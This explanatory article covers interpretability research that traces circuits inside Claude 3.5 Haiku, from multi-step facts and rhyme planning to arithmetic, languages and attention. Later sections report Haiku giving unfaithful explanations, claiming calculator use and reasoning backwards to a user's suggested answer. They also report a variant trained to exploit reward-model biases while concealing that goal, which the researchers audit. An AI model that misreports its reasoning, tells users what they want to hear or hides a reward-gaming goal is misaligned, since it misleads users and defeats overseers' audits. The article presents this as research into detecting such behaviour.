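Here *I* is the identity matrix. The closed form on the right spares the researchers from adding up the terms one by one.

For example, a graph might have three nodes, "Dallas", "Texas" and the output "Austin", with invented edge weights of 3 from "Dallas" to "Texas", 2 from "Texas" to "Austin", and 0.5 directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". "Texas" has only one input, so that edge becomes 1. The edges into "Austin" add up to 2.5, so they become 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 and 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. The only path with more than one step goes from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and its strength is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

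| Source | Target | One step (*A*) | Two steps (*A*²) | Influence (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Texas | Austin | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dallas | Austin | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The direct edge to "Austin" from "Texas" is four times as strong as the one from "Dallas". "Dallas" still has more influence on "Austin" overall, because everything "Texas" contributes comes from "Dallas". If an error node supplied half of the input to "Texas", the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" would fall to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the error node would account for the other 0.4.

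When a graph has several output nodes, the researchers average a feature's influence on each, weighted by the output's probability. Because they use absolute values, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers use influence to decide which parts to keep. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its scaled weight by the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. In the three-node example, the edges from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin" each score 0.8, and the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" scores 0.2. A 98% threshold keeps all three, but an 80% threshold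 would remove the direct edge.

With these settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues measure this share with a completeness score, the proportion of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph and not from error nodes or pruned ones. They chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and call the choice arbitrary. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, different node thresholds gave these results:

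| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Most pruned graphs are larger than the default graph for this prompt, often with hundreds of nodes and thousands of edges, so the researchers explore them in an interactive viewer.

### Labels and supernodes

To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at passages of text in which it is strongly active, the output tokens it promotes, and the features it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to one word or a group of similar words. Many in late layers promote one token, and the researchers name these after the token, as in "say Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

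Feature labels can be wrong. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 problems, so Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all of them. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had made from text examples alone. For example, a feature they had labelled as being for any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Several features in a graph often play the same role, so the researchers group them by hand into supernodes. One of the Texas features on the Dallas prompt is active on text about the state's law and government, but here it serves mainly to indicate Texas.

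One reason for grouping features is that a large CLT splits a concept into many narrow features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. In the smallest CLT, one feature was active on six of the prompts, while in the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one. A smaller CLT would have broader features but would capture less of the model's computation.

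Researchers use their judgement to group features into supernodes. Features in a supernode should generally promote one another and push later features in the same direction. The weight of an arrow between two supernodes is an average of the edges between their members, with more weight on target features that get more of their input from outside their own group. Ameisen and colleagues also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. In the Haiku study, the researchers fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

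### The path from Dallas to Austin

In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities. Both the "Texas" and "say a capital" features feed into "say Austin" features, and both also have direct edges to the output "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku goes through an intermediate "Texas" step. The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features that bypass "Texas", which they describe as shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step kind. A direct edge does not prove that Haiku has memorised the link between the two cities, because CLT features write to all later layers, which makes long-range edges much more prominent than they would be with separate transcoders for each layer.

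One late feature in the graph lowers the logit of the answer, "Austin", although it is typically active just before that word. The researchers found similar features on other prompts and suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but are uncertain about their exact role. The late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues studied in Chinchilla 7B also lower the logit of the leading token.

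### Inhibiting the supernodes

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the features' contributions inside Haiku itself. They used a procedure called constrained patching:

1. They run Haiku on the prompt and record the output of every MLP.
2. They choose an intervention layer and run Haiku again. Up to that layer, they replace each MLP output with the recorded one plus a multiple of the chosen features' decoder vectors.
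3. After that layer, the MLPs run normally, and the researchers measure what happens to later features and to the output. The attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

The replacement in step 2 prevents double counting. A feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the change at layer 2 may cause part of the change at layer 3. Adding the feature's decoder vector at both layers while the MLPs are running would apply that part twice.

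To inhibit a supernode, the researchers set its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Setting them to zero often has too little effect on the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals instead of Austin. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affected "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Haiku therefore seems to identify the state and determine that the answer should be a capital through largely separate pathways.

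Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Constrained patching guarantees that features before the intervention layer change as the graph predicts, because the change follows directly from the edges. The drop in "Texas" after the researchers inhibited "Dallas" may therefore tell us little, depending on which layer they chose. Effects further along the path, such as a change in the output, can differ from what the graph predicts, so they do test it. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects on the model's output the most important.

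Inhibiting "Dallas" can't separate the two-step path from the shortcut, because both begin with "Dallas". To test the "Texas" step, the researchers had to change that step while leaving "Dallas" in place.

### Swapping Texas for California

The researchers first built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same structure, except that "California" replaced "Texas" and "say Sacramento" replaced "say Austin". They then inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland graph, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

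If the answer depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have changed the answer. The experiment shows that the state features can determine the answer, but not how much they contribute on the unaltered prompt. Researchers often have to set features that were inactive on a prompt well above their usual activations, and a large enough increase could override a shortcut that normally contributes to the answer.

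The swap also doesn't show whether the "California" features represent the state in general or something closer to the answer itself, because Sacramento is the correct answer to the Oakland prompt. Prakash and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in Llama 3 by choosing prompts for which their algorithm predicted "beer", which was not the correct answer to either prompt. A comparable test here would be to insert the "California" features into a prompt that asks for something else about the state containing Dallas, such as its largest city. The features' labels and the matching structure of the two graphs favour the interpretation that they represent the state.

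Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the "Texas" features with features for other places, with similar results. The swaps that needed a larger injection to change the answer all involved places that are not US states. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit Haiku uses for this prompt.

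## Case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Dallas prompt is the first of ten cases in the Haiku study. Lindsey and colleagues present the cases as existence proofs that particular mechanisms operate in at least one context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but cannot guarantee it. They chose cases in which the method had revealed something interesting, and warn that the limits of their tools make this a biased sample. They tried to choose each case before running interventions on it, so that the results would not influence the choice.

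### Rhyming couplets

One prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in a poem about a carrot. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a word that meets both conditions. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers expected this and had set out to show that the model does not plan ahead.

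In the graph for "rabbit", some of the most important features are active at the new-line token that ends the first line, before Haiku has written any of the second. Features at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", and these activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features promote "say rabbit" features, which promote the word itself.

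Claude 3.5 Haiku may have candidate endings for a line of a poem in place before it starts the line. To test this, the researchers changed the features at the new-line token. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at each token in turn. Only the change at the new-line token affected the final word.

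The planned word also influences the words leading up to it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording at this point to suit "habit". When the researchers had Haiku rewrite the whole line under the interventions, it changed the sentence structure to reach the new ending.

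To test this beyond one couplet, the researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In one poem, moonlight "illuminating the peaceful night" became moonlight lighting the path of a lone white rabbit. One of the "rabbit" lines listed as a success ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word. The 70% figure also depends partly on what counts as a match.

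The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may lack features for some planned words, or Haiku may not always plan. The 25-poem experiment doesn't settle this, because it tests whether Haiku can write towards a word that researchers place at the new line, not how often Haiku places one there itself. It is also unclear how a model would represent a more complicated plan, such as the structure of an argument. Each candidate ending in the couplet has its own features, and Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could cover every complex plan.

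### Two-digit addition

When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the attribution graph showed several calculations running in parallel. Most people would instead add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using three paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a "sum is near 92" feature. Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a "sum ends in 5" feature. Together, these two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The third path works at a precision between the other two.

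The researchers call the "6 + 9" feature a lookup-table feature, because it acts like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. They argue that the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose a feature receives one contribution, *u*(*a*), from the first number and another, *v*(*b*), from the second. Its pre-activation is *h*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*), apart from a constant. Then

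*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4)

because each side adds the same four contributions. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both take the feature above its threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must do so too, even though neither equals 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A later feature can do it by combining lookup-table features, such as one for 1 + 4 and one for 2 + 3.

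To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of each group of features in turn. Reversing the features for the last digit of either number suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the "sum is near 92" features mostly intact. Reversing the low-precision features of either number suppressed the estimate and did not affect the last-digit path. The two paths therefore operate largely independently until they combine.

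The changes in the answers were partly predictable. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against overinterpreting such patterns.

The mechanism resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3. Ameisen and colleagues also describe the connections between the heuristics, and call the result a graph of heuristics.

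The "6 + 9" feature is also active on text that contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the next number was the end minute of an observation. That observation began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the answer ended in 5. In an academic citation, the feature helped Haiku predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature on this prompt, the predicted year changed to 1998, as the graph implies.

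The feature therefore performs the same step in quite different settings, but it is unexplained how Haiku recognises that a citation requires addition. Haiku has to identify the journal, connect it to a founding date and select the right two numbers before it can use the addition features. The *Polymer* graph shows this process only as two groups of features, one responding to the journal's approximate founding date and the other to the last digit of its founding year.

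Haiku correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27 instead of the intermediate result, 9. In the graph, the "4 + 5" features promote the answer "9" directly, but they also feed into features that use 9 as a step in a longer calculation. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the second route. The researchers suggest that this may be a general strategy for reusing a calculation, though they base the idea on a single graph.

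### Features shared between languages

A model that answers in many languages could use a separate circuit for each or share one circuit among them. To find out which Haiku does, Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so that the next token would be the answer.

The three graphs have the same structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, and these groups include features that respond to text in many languages. Other features, active at the quotation mark and elsewhere, track the language of the prompt and help select the right word for "large". Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The features that most influence the answer therefore vary more between languages than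 they appear to in the simplified diagram.

The researchers then replaced each part of the task separately.

| Part replaced | Features suppressed | Features inserted | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Antonym" | "Synonym" | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Word | The size aspect of "small" | The temperature aspect of "hot" | An antonym of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
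| Language | Features that detect the prompt's language | The same kind of features for another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The inserted "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts, yet they produced suitable French and Chinese answers, which is good evidence that the three languages share these parts of the circuit. The researchers had to set the "synonym" features to six times their original activation, which they call unnatural. However, the answer changed at about four times the original activation in every language, which suggests that the features act through much the same mechanism in all three.

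To measure sharing more generally, the researchers took paragraphs on a range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on at least one. For example, if an English paragraph activates 100 features and its French translation activates 80, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60 / 120, or 50%. They compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

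The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers, which handle the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. Anthropic's researchers report that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does, and they see this as a sign that larger models share more of their representations. With only two models, each with its own transcoder, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from size.

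Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's representations are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default output. Many of the shared largeness features have stronger direct connections to "large" or "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, and those words depend more on an extra set of language-specific features. English quotation marks also inhibit some features that would otherwise suppress the English word.

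The graphs don't explain the step that turns "small" into "large". The antonym features seem to act by changing where attention heads attend, but the method treats attention patterns as fixed. The researchers therefore draw this link as a dotted line and call it a concrete counterexample showing a weakness in their method.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Language models sometimes state false information as fact, a failure known as hallucination. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku writes that he plays pickleball, although it has no information about him. Training on ordinary text naturally leads to this guess, because such a sentence nearly always continues with a sport. When a user asks in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. The conversational training that makes a model an assistant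 discourages guessing, and the researchers looked for the circuit that makes Haiku decline to answer.

In the graph for the first word of the apology, one path starts from the mention of sport and promotes the name of a sport. A stronger path runs through "can't answer" features, which are generally active where an assistant corrects a user or lacks the information to reply. These features get much of their input from features that are active in any conversation with a user, which suggests that Haiku declines to answer by default. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen the effect, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

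If Haiku declines to answer by default, something must switch that default off when it knows the answer. The researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Haiku replied "Basketball". An ordinary attribution graph would not show how the default is switched off, because it leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt. The researchers therefore compared this prompt with the earlier one and added the earlier prompt's "can't answer" features to the analysis. These features were weaker or inactive on the Jordan prompt. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.

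When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Most other interventions also agreed with the graph, but activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong relative to the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

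The same circuit may explain a hallucination that Haiku produces without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Haiku names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher who co-wrote the study, it declines.

On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt are active, though more weakly. The researchers suggest that Haiku recognises the name, and that this suppresses its default refusal even though Haiku cannot recall a paper. Once it has started to answer, it produces a plausible guess. When the researchers substantially inhibited these features, Haiku declined to answer. Activating them on the Batson question made it invent a paper, and the effect grew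 with the strength of activation.

Recognizing whether a name is familiar would be enough to explain these results. Haiku might also have a more direct way to check whether it can retrieve the answer, but the experiments do not reveal one. Lindsey's team suggests that the circuit for judging whether Haiku knows an answer may be partly separate from the circuit for finding it, in which case the two could give conflicting results, as they seem to in the Karpathy example. The team did not trace how the "known answer" features arise for other kinds of question.

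### Explanations that do not match the computation

Haiku can also describe its own method incorrectly. After it correctly answered 95 to "What is 36+59?", the researchers asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph for this conversation contained the same estimation and lookup-table features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to calculate by a separate process that it cannot describe.

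In that example, the explanation comes after the answer. A mismatch matters more in a chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because users may rely on that text to check how it reached the result. The researchers compared three cases.

In the first example, Haiku has to calculate the square root of 0.64. It writes 0.8, and the graph shows features for the square root of 64, so the written step matches a calculation inside the model.

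The second case requires the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot calculate directly. Haiku says it used a calculator, although it has no access to one, and gives a number. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a calculation that the graph misses. For example, Haiku might favour certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

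The third case uses the same cosine, but the user says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem multiplies the cosine by 5, and Haiku gives the cosine as 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. In the graph, features for the suggested "4" and the multiplier "5" feed into a "4 / 5 → 0.8" group, which promotes the digit 8. Haiku therefore seems to have worked backwards from the suggested answer, which the researchers call motivated reasoning.

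The researchers inhibited each group of features in this path, and each time the later groups weakened. Inhibiting the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved Haiku away from answering 0.8. The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer without changing the model's internals. In the cosine problem, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the number the user suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

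The second test matters because a single reply could look reasonable by chance. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76, so 0.8 is close to correct. Without looking inside the model, the only way to tell that the number depends on the suggested answer is to change the suggestion.

The graph begins once the "4" has reached the place where Haiku writes the cosine. It does not show why Haiku attended to the suggestion, again because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues speculate that features for using hints, or for agreeing with the user, may play a part. They also note that they had a clear guess about the result before they started, which someone checking a model for hidden reasoning often would not have. They do not yet know whether faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in a consistent way that software could detect across many prompts.

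### A model with a hidden goal

The last case tests whether the method can find a motive that a model does not disclose. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models. A reward model scores a language model's replies during training, and the language model learns to produce replies that score highly. If the reward model has a bias, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, the language model may learn to exploit it.

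The variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed biases in reward models. Marks and colleagues then trained it directly to exploit some of these biases and left others out. In the process, it also became more likely to exploit the biases they had left out, as well as new ones they described only in the prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just separate habits. The training also penalised any mention of the biases, so the model did not reveal this aim when asked.

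Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text. This text included the fictional documents but no conversations or examples of the biased behaviour. One feature represented the reward-model biases described in the fictional study. On pretraining text, it was active almost only in passages that mentioned the study or its biases.

The researchers tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active on between 19% and 100% of the conversations, and on at most 3% of the plain versions. The researchers conclude that the training tied the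 idea of these biases to the assistant character, so the idea is present in every conversation.

They then built graphs for three biased replies and inhibited the bias features in each.

| User's request | Biased reply | Trained directly? | Result of inhibiting the bias features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a rhyming verse about the task of writing the poem | No | Probability of the added verse fell from about 48% to about 12% |
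| Top law schools | Adds advice to call 9-1-1 about crimes, or to vote | Calling 9-1-1: no. Voting: yes | Calling 9-1-1 fell from 42% to 6% of 50 sampled replies, and voting from 56% to 0% |
| The best ingredient for a soup, in one word | "Chocolate" | Yes | Answer changed to "vegetables" |

In the first two graphs, the bias features receive input from features for conversations and AI assistants, and combine with features for the topic, such as poetry or law, to activate features for adding something to a finished reply. In the law-school example, the bias features also contribute to features for reporting emergencies and encouraging people to vote. The bias features are always active in conversation, and the topic determines which bias the model acts on.

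In the chocolate graph, by contrast, the bias features promote "chocolate" only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Most of the effect comes from direct positive connections to the word from features with no obvious link to chocolate, such as those for herbs and aromatic ingredients. The researchers think that training created a hard-wired habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject is food, alongside the general tendency to please reward models.

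The researchers steered the bias features negatively, which can do more than cancel their normal contribution, so the change from "chocolate" to "vegetables" doesn't show that the weak path was essential. Direct training also cannot be the whole reason for the hard-wired path, because the model was trained to encourage voting as well, and inhibiting the bias features eliminated that advice completely.

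This was an easier test than a real audit would be. The researchers already knew the goal, and the training data contained documents describing it, so the transcoder had ample opportunity to learn a matching feature. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether they could detect a subtler goal that no document spells out. They also do not know how such goals develop during training, or when one becomes a permanent part of the assistant character. They would treat finding nothing suspicious in another model as only modest evidence of safety, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

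## Later circuit work on Claude models

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head read from one token instead of another. On some prompts, that is the main thing to explain. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic do not consider this a useful explanation, because it doesn't show how the model picked out that token. Their method adds this information. Anthropic's researchers have since used it to study one behaviour of Haiku in much greater detail, and to investigate a newer Claude model before its release.

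### Explaining where a head attends

A head computes the query and the key behind each attention score by multiplying the residual stream by two matrices, *W*_Q and *W*_K. Combining the two matrices into *W*_QK = *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K gives

score = *x*_qᵀ *W*_QK *x*_k

where *x*_q and *x*_k are the residual-stream vectors at the query and key positions. Kamath and colleagues write each vector as a sum of learned features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features:

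*a*_i *b*_j (*v*_iᵀ *W*_QK *v*_j)

Here *a*_i and *v*_i are the activation and direction of a feature on the query side, and *b*_j and *v*_j are those of a feature on the key side. These products, plus the constant and error terms, add up exactly to the score. Researchers can sort the products by size to see which pairs of concepts contributed most to the score. The method, called QK attribution, expands the score much as Lieberum and colleagues did for Chinchilla, but each product now has a labelled feature on both the query and key sides.

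Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, an edge can join features many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with the distance. If a signal crosses five layers with ten heads each, and can pass through one head or skip the layer each time, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. Each route along an edge then passes through at most one head, so the researchers can calculate each head's share of the edge.

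A drawback of this change is that effects passing through MLPs are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, so an edge may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt being analysed. The researchers also tried two designs that build features for the attention layers, but rejected them because reconstruction errors accumulated across layers and error nodes dominated the graphs.

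Their most detailed example is a yes-or-no question. Haiku replies "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected Haiku to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

The model's "Yes" on the yellow banana prompt traced back to a "plausible properties of things" feature, and its "No" on the red banana prompt traced back to a "discordant statements" feature. Both features got strong input from features at the token "banana", and these inputs were too similar on the two prompts to explain the different answers. But different attention heads carried them, the concordance heads on the yellow prompt and the discordance heads on the red prompt.

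QK attribution showed what activates each set. The table uses invented numbers, with an activation of 3 for the colour feature and 4 for the "banana" feature.

| Query side | Key side | Term in a concordance head | Term in a discordance head |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" | "Banana" | 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6.0 | 3 × 4 × (−0.4) = −4.8 |
| "Red" | "Banana" | 3 × 4 × (−0.4) = −4.8 | 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6.0 |

A concordance head attends to "banana" when the colour fits and writes a signal that the statement is plausible, while a discordance head attends to it when the colour does not fit and writes a signal that the statement is implausible.

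To test this, the researchers took the yellow prompt and changed only the queries of these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Haiku's answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

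The concordance heads also seem to check arithmetic. When the prompt asks whether 18 + 5 = 23, a query feature at "23" responds to numbers separated by intervals of 5. It raises the heads' scores if the second number in the sum is 5 and lowers them if it is 6. Haiku therefore seems to check the sum without first calculating it. The evidence for this comes from attention patterns and attributions, as the researchers did not run the kind of interventions they ran on the banana question.

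The method also fills in a link that Lindsey and colleagues could only draw as a dotted line in their study of antonyms. On the French prompt for the opposite of "petit", a limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" features to "large" features, and "opposite" features on the query side help direct their attention. When the researchers inhibited these "opposite" features, Haiku predicted "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). This explains where the heads attend, but not how their OV parts turn "small" into "large".

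For "Aunt Sally", the heads attend both to names in general and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", Haiku predicted other typical aunt names. This required intervening on 3–10% of all heads, probably because later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

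QK attribution explains attention scores, but softmax makes tokens compete for attention, so a head may attend to "Sally" because "Sally" scores highly or because something suppressed the alternatives. Researchers still have to look for suppression by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left out positional information, which should matter if a text mentions two aunts and the model has to choose the more recent one.

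### How Haiku tracks the length of a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed width, so a model trained on them has to learn where lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first published online in October 2025) examines how Haiku does this. The task is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model's input is a sequence of tokens with no character counts or visible margin.

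In one prompt, earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters, and the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so Haiku predicts a line break. When the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which makes only 46, so Haiku writes it. The researchers also rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

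The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt outlines the computation. Features for the position in the current line and for the width of the previous line activate features for the number of characters left. These combine with "say aluminum" features to activate a feature that predicts a line break. Gurnee and colleagues then studied how the model represents each quantity and carries out each step.

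Ten features respond to the number of characters in the line so far. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and are wider at higher counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

Two neighbouring features are usually active together, so the researchers suspected that the features approximated a continuous curve. They averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. The researchers call such a curve a feature manifold. Each position along the curve represents a count, and the ten features mark points on it.

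The researchers argue that a curve is a good compromise for representing counts up to 150. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions of the residual stream. Placing the counts along a straight line would need only one, but the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1 to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. A winding curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length.

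A separate set of features at each line-break token represents the width of the line it ends. Attention heads called boundary heads compare this width with the number of characters so far in the current line. The QK part of each head rotates one of the curves that represent the count and the width relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

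A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the rotation helps. Suppose the model places each count and each width on a circle, at 6° per character, so a width of 50 is at 300°. If the head rotates the count by 30°, a count of 45 is also at 300°, and the dot product is greatest with five characters left. A count of 30 rotates to 210°, at a right angle to the width, so the dot product is zero. For a width of 40, the same rotation puts the maximum at a count of 35, so one head can handle lines of any width. If the count and width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking at a particular distance from the edge.

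In Haiku, the rotation raises the cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors from at most about 0.25 to almost 1. A single boundary head can produce nearly the same output at 5 and 17 characters from the edge, so Haiku uses several with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the relevant distances.

Late in Haiku, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the model adds the two vectors, a flat boundary separates the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. The researchers calculated this boundary from averages, and it scored 0.91 on real text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the error comes from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word, and some from reducing the problem to three dimensions.

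The counting was the most complicated part. Five attention heads in the first layer produce a fairly accurate estimate, and heads in the next layer refine it. Each head first attends to the previous line break, then after a certain number of tokens spreads its attention over the most recent tokens instead.

The head turns this pattern into an estimate at a rate of about four characters per token. For example, a hypothetical head might attend only to the line break for 8 tokens and then spread its attention over up to 12 more. While it attends to the line break, it writes an estimate of about 8 × 4 = 32 characters. Once it no longer attends to the line break, it writes about 20 × 4 = 80. Real heads also correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Together, heads with different ranges cover the whole line. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis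 because attention affected the count representation four times as much.

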